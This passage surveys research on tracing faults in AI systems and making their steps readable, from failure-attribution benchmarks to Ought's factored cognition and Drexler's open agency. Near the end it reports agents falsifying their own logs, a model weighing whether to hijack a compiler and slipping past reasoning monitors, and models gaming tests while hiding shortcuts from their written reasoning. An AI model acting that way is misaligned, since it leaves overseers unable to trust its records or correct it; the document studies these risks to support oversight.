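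Meta goes further than the seams proposal by gradually moving work from the model to the rules. When the model's decisions and human reviewers' labels show a stable pattern, software proposes a rule for it. Engineers test the rule on human-labelled cases, then run it on live data without acting on its results. A person must approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data. One broad rule would have settled more cases automatically but missed more data of a sensitive kind. Engineers saw this in the trial run and narrowed the rule before it took effect.

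The records make decisions by a rule easy to explain, because anyone with the stored evidence and the right version of the rule can reproduce the result exactly. Meta says that its engineers once reconstructed why a field had received its label without running the language model again. It does not say whether a rule or the model had made that decision, which matters because the record of a model's decision holds the evidence it received and cited, but the cited evidence may not be what determined the answer. The confidence score is also the model's own estimate, so Meta compares these scores with how often human reviewers find the labels correct.

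One of Meta's bugs shows how a fault can go unnoticed when a system still returns valid results. The classifier hides any existing privacy label from the model so that the model cannot just copy it. A mistake in how the rules handled hidden information kept some of them from matching, and their cases went silently to the language model instead. Both routes return results in the same format, so the format gave the systems that used them no sign of the fault. Engineers kept adding rules, but the share of cases that rules settled stopped rising. It rose again as soon as they fixed the mistake. Each record presumably showed that no rule had matched, but only someone who knew that a rule should have matched could have recognized the fault from it.

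Another team at Meta compared this design with three alternatives and chose it for its own system. The team reported that decisions were more consistent and easier to debug. Meta gives no figures for the comparison and does not publish the classifier's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often a well-documented decision is wrong.

For doubtful cases, Meta has a test that removes one piece of evidence at a time and asks the model to classify the field again, so it does not rely on the model's own account. If removing a single weak clue changes the label, the case goes to a person. A similar experiment might have explained the label "bicycle" in Tempe. Ten pieces of evidence require ten extra runs, although trying every combination would require more than a thousand. The test could show that the label depended on, say, which team owned the data, but not why the model let that outweigh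 a note saying that the field contained email addresses.

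## Finding the faulty part: an image-captioning experiment and the logs of AI agents

Engineers can apply a test like Meta's to a whole system by correcting one part's output, letting the other parts run as usual, and checking whether the final result improves. This is one approach to fault attribution, or working out which part caused a failure and at which step. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues tried this test on a system that captions photographs.

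### Repairing one part at a time

The captioning system has three trained parts. A detector lists words for what the photograph shows, chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000, and gives each a score. A caption writer, an early kind of language model, turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the photograph. A ranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

Even a single bad caption can be hard to trace to one faulty part. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender", but with a low score of 0.57. The writer had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the ranker had chosen that sentence despite the score.

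The researchers had no better versions of the three parts to swap in, so they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to do each part's job. Workers repaired the detector by correcting its lists of objects and activities. They repaired the writer, without seeing the photograph, by striking out sentences that were badly worded or made no sense. They repaired the ranker by looking at the photograph and choosing from the system's ten best captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining parts, and had workers rate the final caption from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5.

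The table gives the results for 1,000 photographs.

| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Caption writer | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

A better ranker helped more than a better detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had expected. Repairing the writer hardly helped. Workers struck out a quarter of the system's top-ranked captions, but most of the badly worded captions had other faults too. Repairing the ranker also had a limit, because for 19.2 per cent of the photographs most workers found no good caption among the ten. The three repairs together overcame this limit, presumably because corrected word lists led to better sentences for the workers who replaced the ranker to choose from.

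Correcting the activities did not help. The fall from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent amounts to seven photographs and could be chance, but the average rating for language also fell, from 4.51 to 4.43. The writer could not always make a sensible sentence from a correct list, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the writer's statistics made a bear in glasses very unlikely and it wrote about a person instead.

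The full set of repairs cost up to $1,850, which is cheap compared with building three better parts to find out which one matters. But the workers simulated nearly perfect repairs, and engineers' actual improvements would probably be smaller. The method also works only if people can read and correct the parts' output. Workers can correct a list of words, but not the embeddings that pass between the parts of Waymo's software.

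### Why a repair can do harm

Invented figures show how large the harm that Sculley and colleagues warned of can be. Suppose part A makes a mistake half the time and passes its result to part B. Engineers have tuned B to A's mistakes, so B succeeds in 95 per cent of the cases where A is wrong, but in only 80 per cent of the others. The success rate of the whole system is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.875$$

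If the engineers replace A with a perfect version, A is right in every case, and the success rate falls from 87.5 to 80 per cent.

A test of A alone would show an improvement from 50 to 100 per cent, so only a test of the whole system would reveal the harm. The log could also mislead an investigator, because it would show B failing more often than before, on correct input, although the engineers had changed only A. The engineers can remove this entanglement by retraining B on the new A's output. The repair is worthwhile once B succeeds in more than 87.5 per cent of cases.

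### Stack traces and silent failures

In conventional software, programmers often learn the location of a fault without having to search for it. When a program attempts an operation that the language does not allow, it normally stops and prints a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running and the line each had reached. Suppose an online form passes an applicant's income to the bank's ten-line lending rule as text instead of as a number:

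```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "form.py", line 41, in submit
    result = decide(income, debt)
  File "lending.py", line 3, in decide
    if income < MIN_INCOME:
TypeError: '<' not supported between instances of 'str' and 'int'
```

The last line shows that the program failed because it tried to compare text (`str`) with a whole number (`int`). It stopped in line 3 of the lending rule, but the mistake is in the form's code, which should have converted the text to a number. The programmer can find the mistake by going one call up the list.

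A program produces a stack trace only if it detects an error. Horizon recorded the same £8,000 delivery four times without raising an error, so there was no trace to read. AI agents often fail silently too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can make a bad decision early on and continue normally, with the consequences becoming visible only many steps later. The log contains the bad decision, but nothing distinguishes it from the steps around it.

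### Which agent, and at which step?

Some systems divide a task among several agents. One might make the plan, another search the web and a third read files. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed attempts by 127 such systems to answer questions that required research. Software had generated 126 of the systems, and their logs had at most ten steps. People had designed the other, Magentic-One, whose logs had up to 130 steps.

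Three experts marked the agent and the step to blame in each run. They were looking for what the study calls the decisive error. Let τ be the failed run, and let τ<sup>(i,t)</sup> be the same run with the action of agent *i* at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The decisive error is then

$$(i^*, t^*) = \text{the earliest } (i,t) \text{ for which } \tau^{(i,t)} \text{ succeeds}$$

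The captioning experiment made such corrections and measured their effects. For the agents' failures, the experts had to judge the effects by reading the logs and checking the websites the agents had visited. This took 84 hours altogether, nearly half an hour per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers before discussing them.

The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. They tried three methods: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step after another until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking which half of the log contained the mistake. The model was best at naming the agent when it saw the whole log, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. It was best at finding the exact step when it went through the log one step at a time, but its average accuracy was only 14.2 per cent.

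Choosing a step at random would have been right about 12 per cent of the time, so 14.2 per cent is close to guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the faulty steps. They were more useful for finding which agent failed most often. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method attributed the most to the web-browsing agent, as the experts had. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve, even though it doesn't explain any particular failure.

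### The best results of 2026

Newer models do much better on the same test. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models part of the test. On the short logs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4 per cent of cases. On the long logs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 per cent, and Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 per cent. The long-log percentages correspond to only 28 runs, so 39.3 per cent is 11 correct answers.

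A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. Gemma 4B, a small model from Google, blamed the right agent in 60.7 per cent of the long logs but the right step in only 7.1 per cent. If one agent takes most of the steps, blaming it is often a good guess.

Other researchers have trained software specially for the task, and some of their scores are far higher. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 91.4 per cent of the exact faulty steps in a newer test, Who&When Pro, but researchers had planted those errors by interfering with the agents' instructions. On the natural failures of the 2025 test, the same method found 45.4 per cent of the faulty steps in short logs and 33.3 per cent in long ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, with 90.9 per cent on planted errors and 27.1 per cent on natural failures from a different test.

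Part of the gap may come from training data, since Duan and colleagues had 6,257 planted errors to train on and only 218 of those natural failures. Planted errors can also be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to debugging. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined two of the eight systems in Who&When Pro. A simple classifier picked out 95 to 100 per cent of the errors by reading each step's reasoning separately, without comparing steps.

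In one of the two systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, a side effect of how the researchers had inserted it. Models trained on these logs scored almost 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The scores of models without this training fell by at most 9 points. The scores on natural failures are therefore a better guide to what developers could expect.

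These scores fall further when the logs are long. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook a hotel's nightly price for the price of two nights. Later agents checked the budget repeatedly and corrected a different mistake in it, but did not correct the hotel price. The best of six methods, all using the same fairly cheap model, found the exact step in 24.1 per cent of the failures and the responsible role in 51.1 per cent. Always blaming the role most often at fault in that type of task would have identified the right role in 40.3 per cent.

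Incomplete logs only partly explain why faulty steps are hard to find. The logs in the 2025 test contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this made at least 21 per cent of the test's failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built a new test of 220 failures with complete logs. In this test, a debugging agent found the exact faulty step in 17 per cent of cases when it saw only the outputs, and in 30 per cent when it also saw the inputs and the system's configuration. Letting it rerun the system from a suspect step raised this to 33 per cent, so it still missed two thirds of the faulty steps.

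### More than one right answer

People also disagree about which step is to blame. For *LongRCA Bench*, trained students independently annotated some of the same logs. Pairs of students chose the same role 66.1 per cent of the time and the same step 40.3 per cent. In more than a third of the pairs, the chosen steps were over 20 apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, but the students' low agreement makes a model's score of 24.1 per cent look less poor.

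Some disagreement comes from how the faulty step is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 6. Under the rules of *LongRCA Bench*, step 4 is to blame because the error began there. Chen and colleagues would blame step 6, because until then the system could still have recovered. A developer could reasonably fix either agent, or both. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several valid explanations, and reports that language models do well at the task when a test allows for this. In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB similarly named a probable cause and listed contributing factors.

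Another solution is to stop comparing diagnoses with human labels and check whether they lead to a working repair, as the captioning researchers did. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads the log of a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action for it. Software restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the new action. The original agent then continues from there, five times over. Since an agent may succeed on a second attempt anyway, the researchers also restart it five times with its original action:

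$$\text{score} = \text{success rate with the new action} - \text{success rate with the original action}$$

The control matters because agents restarted from a random step with nothing changed succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any of the models.

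One of the runs shows why a single label can mislead, because repairs at two different steps both worked. The agent had handled a customer's claim for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models rewrote the email, which raised the agent's success from one in five attempts to five in five. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its success from none in five to three in five. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and success fell from three in five to none.

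This method finds a point where someone could have corrected the run, which may not be where it first went wrong. It also requires restoring everything the agent affected. That is easy in a simulated shop but harder in a real one, where the customer would already have read the email. *DoVer* (2025) tests explanations of a failure by editing messages between agents and running the system again. It also needs detailed logs and a way to restart from a saved point.

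### Who can change the log

All these methods rely on an accurate log, and a log is evidence only if the part it describes cannot alter it. The lending rule writes its own log, but anyone can check in its code that it records the decision it made. An agent that can run commands on a computer may have access to its log files, and nobody can confirm by inspecting the agent beforehand that it won't alter them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that investigators of a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents found falsified records.

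The obvious precaution is to have separate software write the log and deny the agent access to it. Chen and colleagues collected their logs in roughly this way, using a program that sat between the agents and the language model and copied what passed through, although they did this to make the logs complete, not secure. Hash codes like those around Horizon's data can reveal later changes, but only if the agent cannot replace the codes as well. These measures do not establish whether readers can believe the reasoning that an agent writes into its log.

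Investigators can also compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. In Tempe they checked Uber's data on the car's movements against Volvo's recorders, and in Austin the school bus had its own cameras. If an agent's log shows that it sent an email, the mail server should have a record of it. These checks cover only the agent's dealings with other systems. There is usually no second record of its internal steps, where many of the faulty decisions occur.

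## Dividing a task into readable steps: Ought's experiments and related proposals

AI agents usually decide for themselves how to divide up a task, which is partly why faulty steps are so hard to find afterwards. Programmers can instead choose the steps in advance, give each one a small job and check its result separately. Ought, an American nonprofit, built software this way for Elicit, its tool for finding and summarising scientific papers. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the general idea as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks.

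### Supervising the process or the outcome

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) distinguishes two ways to train a system. Developers who supervise outcomes adjust the whole system until its final answers score well, however it reaches them. To supervise the process, they divide the task into steps that people understand and train or check each step by its own standard.

Ought's example is someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. A network trained on outcomes would go straight from the question to an answer. A system built around a process would search for studies and check whether each one was a randomised trial, had participants similar to her and had a low risk of bias. It would discard the studies that failed and summarise the rest. If she doubted the summary, she could look for a study that the system should have discarded.

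Giving the parts names does not make a system readable. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how a move will change it, and one that evaluates the result. Training adjusts all three together to win games, so, as Ought points out, the prediction network need not contain anything a person would recognise as a model of the game. The embeddings that Waymo's components exchange need not be readable either.

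Ought preferred to supervise the process rather than the outcome for two reasons. For some questions, such as what a policy will do over thirty years, the outcome arrives too late to learn from. And a system trained to get high scores may get them in ways nobody wanted. People already trust some things without a record of results. For example, astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because engineers understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it.

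Ought also saw why developers might abandon readable steps. Almost any system built from such steps can get a better final score if developers train it end to end, but the steps then gradually stop meaning what their names suggest. Image recognition and language processing had already moved to end-to-end training.

### Fixing a program one step at a time

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's team built such programs, in which conventional code called a language model for small jobs. The team started with the simplest version, ran it on papers for which they had correct answers, looked for the step that caused the failures, improved it and ran the program again. A tool called ICE recorded the input, output and source code of every call, so that a developer could open a failed run and look at each step.

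One task was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo. In the first version, a small model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered the question from the top-ranked one. This gave the right answer for 71 per cent of 48 papers. In all 14 failures, the trial did have a placebo, and the ranking step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly.

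The team then wrote a longer program that imitated how they read a paper. One branch listed the groups in the trial, asked whether any of them looked like a placebo group, and checked whether participants could have guessed which group they were in. A second branch asked the placebo question about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent, and the recorded steps showed that almost all of the improvement came from the second branch. Whenever the first branch found a likely placebo group, it also answered that participants might have guessed their group, so its final answer was that the matter was unclear. Without the recorded steps, the team might have credited the improvement to the branch that copied their own reasoning.

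They also tried a few lines of conventional software that anyone can read, which searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" (meaning that participants know which treatment they are getting). This scored 94 per cent, only two papers fewer than the full program. On the harder task of describing the placebo, it scored 10 per cent and the full program scored 65.

| Task | Test set | First version | Final version |
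|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 papers | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 papers | 25% | 65% |
| Which trials does the paper report? | 50 cases | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial have? | 50 cases | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 groups | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing research | 100 questions | 38% | 69% |

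Some of these test sets are small. Describing 13 of 20 placebos correctly is consistent with a true accuracy between about 41 and 85 per cent.

In 51 cases the first version wrongly answered that the paper did not mention how well patients kept to their treatment. Each time, the ranking step had picked the wrong paragraph. When the team gave the answering step the right paragraphs by hand, accuracy on this question rose from 53 to 77 per cent. The ranking step had therefore caused most of the errors, but nearly a quarter of the answers would be wrong even with perfect ranking. Nushi's group used the same test on the captioning system.

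To improve the ranking, the team used the larger model in an indirect way. They gave it a paragraph and the question, and measured how probable it found the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the tokens of that sentence are *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the score is

$$\text{score} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

which is a kind of average of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. A low score means that the model would be surprised to read that the answer is missing, so the paragraph probably contains it. The step had been finding 9 per cent of the relevant paragraphs and now found 76 per cent. The team then added worked examples to the answering step, which had tended to report that compliance was "good" and leave out the figures.

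Other sensible ideas had mixed results. Adding a step that removed redundant paragraphs raised accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent on questions about which trials a paper reported, but lowered it from 61 to 54 per cent on questions about how well patients kept to their treatment. Although every step in the program was readable, the team still had to run it to find out what a change would do.

The final score of 70 per cent on that question is also less impressive than it looks, because the papers gave no information for 79 of the 135 groups. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59 per cent, which is more than the first version scored. The result on language-processing papers is better evidence that the method is general, because the team reused the program developed for medical trials and changed only the worked examples.

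Readable steps helped the team find faults in these experiments, but the team always had the correct answers and used final accuracy to choose between versions of the program. Ought cared most about whether such steps lead to reliable answers when there is no answer key, as with a thirty-year forecast, and the experiments do not show that they do.

### What stronger models changed

Reppert and colleagues say that their steps helped mostly by letting the model make better use of a long paper. Models in 2022 handled long papers poorly. When the team put the paper straight into the prompt, the model scored 69 per cent on whether there was a placebo and 30 per cent on what the placebo was. By 2025, Anthropic's servers could accept a million tokens, many times the length of a typical trial report. A current model can read the whole paper in one call, so a step for picking out paragraphs has lost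 much of its purpose. The old results are weak evidence about whether the same steps would make a current model more accurate.

The team also predicted that models would eventually design the steps themselves, diagnose the errors and adapt the program. Much of that has happened. Current AI research assistants plan their own searches and delegate work to other agents. But the work on fault attribution shows that this makes errors harder to trace. An agent's step has no fixed task and no reference answer to check it against, and even the best models miss most of the faulty steps in long logs. In the placebo program, by contrast, the team could identify the failed step in each of the 14 cases.

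So the argument for hand-made steps now rests mainly on inspection, which takes extra work. In a 2022 comparison by Uesato's group, which Reppert and colleagues summarise, feedback on each step of a maths problem made the reasoning more correct and easier to interpret, but required more human labelling than feedback on the answer. The extra work might be worthwhile for a hospital that must defend its choice of treatment, but probably not for someone who wants a quick summary.

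### Open agency: separate parts propose, criticise and act

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues for dividing much bigger jobs, such as building a factory or developing a drug, in a similar way, rather than handing each to a single AI agent that makes its plans internally and then carries them out. Several models would propose different plans, and other models would criticise them. People would choose a plan with the critics' help. Separate agents would then carry it out in small stages, each with a budget and a deadline, while further models monitored the work and people revised the plan along the way.

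The models that fill these roles can be arbitrarily capable, and one model could in principle fill all of them, but Drexler wants the roles kept separate. The model that proposes a plan has to write it down because a different model will carry it out, and no one else can use a plan that exists only as numbers inside a network. He also suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. He is more cautious about whether people will always understand the plans.

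Booking a trip, which Drexler mentions as an everyday case, illustrates this. One model drafts five itineraries, others check the prices and connections, the traveller picks an itinerary, and a booking agent with a spending limit makes the reservations. If the trip goes wrong, an investigator can see which itineraries the traveller rejected, what the checking models objected to and what the booking agent received.

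But critics help only if they recheck the facts. The agents in *LongRCA Bench* that kept checking a trip's budget without correcting the hotel price were working from the wrong figure and presumably trusted it. A critic that independently looked up the price would have had a much better chance of catching the error.

The arrangement also takes a lot of computing. One reader who defended the proposal in a comment on Drexler's essay guessed 10 to 20 times as much as a single model. Drexler thinks that single agents may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving. On that view, his proposal would do little to help investigate a crash like the one in Tempe.

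### Cognitive emulation: marking what nobody understands

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London AI company Conjecture, uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most neural networks count as Magic, and so does a good deal of human intuition, which would include much of a loan officer's judgement. Conjecture accepts that useful systems need some Magic, but wants developers to use as little as possible and to record where and why they use it.

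The comparison it draws is with Rust, a programming language designed to prevent certain errors in the use of memory. Here are two ways to read the eighth item in a list of prices (Rust counts from zero):

```
let a = prices[7];
let b = unsafe { *prices.get_unchecked(7) };
```

If the list has only five items, the first line stops the program with an error. The second line skips the check and may return whatever is in that part of memory. Rust accepts it only because the programmer has written `unsafe`, which means that she takes responsibility for it. A reviewer can search a large program for that word and begin with the riskiest lines.

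Conjecture also wants its systems to solve problems the way people do. A chess program of this kind would be good at chess for the same reasons that a human player is. Conjecture hopes that such a system would have roughly human abilities and fail in ways people recognise, so that developers could put a limit on what it might do. As a test, the company proposes that replacing the people in any organisation with these systems should not drastically change how the organisation behaves. It concedes that this is a slower route to powerful AI. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, is much stronger and in some sense simpler than Deep Blue, which took a great deal of specialised human work.

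By December 2024 the company had built tactics.dev, a service for running programs that combine code with calls to language models, and CTAC, a programming language for writing them. Leahy and Alfour (2024) present both in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* and call CTAC an early proof of concept. CTAC was only the second of five phases, the fifth being cognitive emulation, although work on the later phases had begun.

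In the roadmap's example, a single line with the command `$do` asks a language model to name a random fluffy mammal. Such a command marks a model call in much the same way as `unsafe` marks a risky line in Rust. A lending program in this style might read:

```
income   = read_field(form, "income")
summary  = $do("summarise the applicant's letter in one sentence")
decision = $do("decide whether to lend")
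```

A reviewer can see at once which two lines depend on a model. The marks are identical, although a bad summary does far less damage than a bad decision. In Rust, an `unsafe` block is often a few lines long, and an expert can work out whether it is correct. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so the marks show where the program is opaque but give little idea of how much opaque computation each one covers.

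Leahy and Alfour also discuss Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the computer game Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them later. Since people can read the programs, a developer can review them before they run, stop them while they run or study the record afterwards. Readable code can still be badly organised. Voyager's early programs had sensible names such as `craftChest.js`, but it later produced `catchFiveFishSafely.js` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`. A few hundred overlapping programs like these would burden any reviewer, and Leahy and Alfour regard preventing this as the main problem of their third phase.

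### When the hard thinking sits in one step

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected to an earlier version of Drexler's idea. If none of the separate parts is very intelligent, he expects the system to be too weak to matter. If one of them is, that part contains everything that makes a powerful AI hard to trust, and dividing up the rest has not helped.

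He was concerned with controlling the system, but his argument also applies to legibility. A drug company's log might show that a model received a description of a disease and returned a molecule. A reader could understand both entries but would not see the important reasoning, which happened inside the model.

Drexler's later essay answers part of this. He expects safety to come from how the parts check and limit one another, and does not assume that they are weak. This approach works best when a proposal is easier to check than to produce. A short program can add up the cost of an itinerary, whoever or whatever wrote it, and laboratories can test a molecule, although that takes years. A thirty-year forecast is hard to check, so Soares's objection still mostly applies there. Ought argues more modestly that reducing the amount of opaque computation helps even if some remains.

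### Tasks that may not divide

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, doubts that people can divide up problems in general. He agrees that some problems divide well, as factory assembly lines show. But he argues that anyone who relies on division as a general method has to divide the sub-problems too, and that one that can't be divided is enough to spoil the result. Critics reply that companies routinely do what no individual could. Wentworth answers that a company can leave one employee to do the hardest thinking alone, whereas these proposals require every piece to be small.

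In Ought's experiments, asking about each paragraph separately worked very well for finding out whether a trial used a placebo, since one clear sentence is often enough to tell. It was not enough for describing the placebo, because the details tend to be spread across a paper. The program had to collect several paragraphs and have the model read them together, which made that step larger and harder to check.

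A language model can also answer every sub-question correctly and still get the full question wrong. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ofir Press's group in which a model failed on about 40 per cent of the questions whose sub-questions it had all answered correctly. Having the model write out its reasoning reduced these failures, and having it ask itself follow-up questions reduced them further.

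Small errors also add up over many steps. If a program has 20 steps, each is right 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer, then the program is right in only

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

or 67 per cent of cases, provided the mistakes are independent. A developer who tested any one step would find it nearly perfect.

### Sound steps and a bad whole

A system can also go wrong even when no step contains an obvious mistake. In a comment on Drexler's essay, one reader pointed out that models with budgets could come under pressure to win larger budgets, even if each model was mostly well behaved. Other readers compared the proposal to markets and bureaucracies, which can produce results that none of the people in them intended.

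Wentworth describes how this might happen when many models answer sub-questions and pass the answers upwards. Occasionally, a model ignores its question and sends up a striking claim, arguing that the person at the top urgently needs to hear it. Most such claims go no further. The few that reach the top have persuaded every model on the way, but they may still be false. This selection happens even if every model is honest and does its best.

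One reply is that human organisations suffer because people pursue their own interests, which copies of a single model might not do. Wentworth says he saw plenty of coordination problems in companies of about 20 people who were all trying to cooperate. Neither side has tested its view on systems of language models, so they mostly disagree about how far experience with people applies to such systems.

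An experiment Ought reported in 2020 gives a little evidence about whether step-by-step checking can catch a bad argument. Participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review. They could tell some of the invalid arguments from the valid ones, because an argument for a false claim sometimes needed an implausible step. But an invalid argument can also consist of steps that each look reasonable, and someone has to read the whole argument to catch the problem.

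### Whether the text reports the computation

All of these designs depend on text that one step passes to the next. An investigator reading that text wants to know whether it affected the result and whether it accurately describes how the model reached that result.

Programmers can guarantee that written reasoning affects the output by controlling what each step receives. Reppert and colleagues explain that if one model call writes out its reasoning, and another has to answer from that text with no other information that would let it solve the task, the text must have contributed to the answer. There is no such guarantee when a model writes its reasoning and its answer in the same call. NVIDIA's driving model does not provide one either, because it plans its route from the images as well as the text.

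This guarantee doesn't cover how the earlier call arrived at its text. Suppose a model reads a paragraph and reports that it describes a placebo. The log shows that the program used the report, but the model may have understood the paragraph, reacted to the word "capsule", or remembered the trial from its training data. The report would read the same in all three cases. To check whether the word mattered, a developer could remove it and run the step again, as Meta does with its pieces of evidence.

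Training could also make the text less accurate. A model might get a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. If developers penalise the model whenever its written reasoning mentions such a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

Someone who read only the reasoning could not tell which of these had happened, because mentions of shortcuts would become rarer either way. To find out, the developers would have to compare what the model wrote with what it did.

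One form of process supervision rewards a model for steps that people approve of. If people judge a step by how its explanation reads, training may improve the explanation without changing the step. Ought's experiments mostly avoided this danger because the team improved the program by rewriting prompts and rearranging steps, and seldom trained a model on its own output. The danger is also smaller when a step produces something people can check without the explanation, such as a selected paragraph.

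Written reasoning is still useful to monitors. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, summarises Google's safety report on the model of that name, which found the model's reasoning readable by default. In one passage, the model decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Because the model did not go ahead, a monitor that saw only its actions would have missed this. The report also found that the model can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to do so, but that this makes it worse at hard tasks. This suggests that the model needs written reasoning for hard problems and can more easily leave things out when the problem is simple. Monitors can therefore rely on the text more to catch difficult sabotage than to catch something as easy as deleting a file.

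## Having the network write plain code: the Constructability prototype and Stockfish

A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. Code that a model writes does not have this problem, because the computer runs the code itself and can do so without the model. In *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) propose having a powerful language model write AI systems as conventional software, which people would audit and deploy while keeping the model inside a laboratory.

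The model would improve the system through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, shown as lines to add and delete, which a reviewer can accept or reject. Segerie and Gédéon give the example of software that scores job applications and has learned to mark down applicants whose CVs suggest they are women. In plain code, that penalty would be a visible step that a reviewer could delete without retraining anything, and the version history would show which pull request introduced it.

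They accept that code alone may not be enough for tasks such as recognising images, so their systems could keep some neural components, as long as each is small and has a narrow job. In their prototype, no network has more than three layers or 1,000 weights.

### A flower recogniser made of six networks

The prototype detects whether a photograph shows a flower from one category of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Most of these flowers are daisies, whose heads have petals around a central disk. Four small networks each detect one part of the flower, and two even smaller ones combine their results.

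| Network | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Petal | 960 | about 90% |
| Disk | 960 | about 90% |
| Leaf | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | 960 | about 90% |
| Flower head (combines petal and disk) | 25 | 85% |
| Whole flower (combines flower head, leaf and stem) | 25 | 76% |

An ordinary network with about 1,000 weights scored 92 per cent. The six networks in the readable design have 3,890 weights in total, nearly four times as many, but the design made three times as many mistakes. Half of the test pictures showed the right kind of flower, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The ordinary network may also have used clues that the list of parts leaves out, such as grass in the background.

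Much of the work was less automatic than the proposal requires. Existing software cut the photographs into segments, and a language model was supposed to sort these into petals, leaves and so on. The researchers tried two models, found both too unreliable, and sorted the segments by hand. Current models might be reliable enough. But the researchers report no results for the central part of their plan, in which a model improves the system through a series of pull requests. The prototype mainly tests whether small networks with named jobs can work together.

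It produced one encouraging result on that question. The researchers replaced the petal network with another, trained from a different random start on slightly different pictures. They did not retrain the rest of the system and saw no noticeable fall in accuracy, though they give no figures.

### What a named value can carry

Programmers can usually replace one part of a conventional program if the new part passes on the same kind of result. This is less certain with trained parts, because one may depend on small differences in another's output. Suppose engineers train the petal network and the flower-head network together, rewarding them only for the right final answer. The petal network might output 0.81 for a petal beside a yellow disk and 0.84 for a petal beside a brown one, and the flower-head network might depend on that difference, although a log would show a confident "petal" in both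 cases. A new petal network trained separately would not reproduce the difference, so swapping it in would reduce accuracy.

Since accuracy held up in the prototype, the flower-head network probably relied on something that both petal networks detect. That may not be petals, since both petal networks learned from similar pictures, mostly of daisies, and might both tend to respond to anything white and narrow.

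Researchers have studied such hidden information in concept bottleneck models, which are networks that must predict a list of named concepts before they give an answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses the example of grading arthritis from an X-ray. One network, *g*, turns the X-ray *x* into values for concepts such as bone spurs, and a second network, *f*, turns these values into a grade:

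$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

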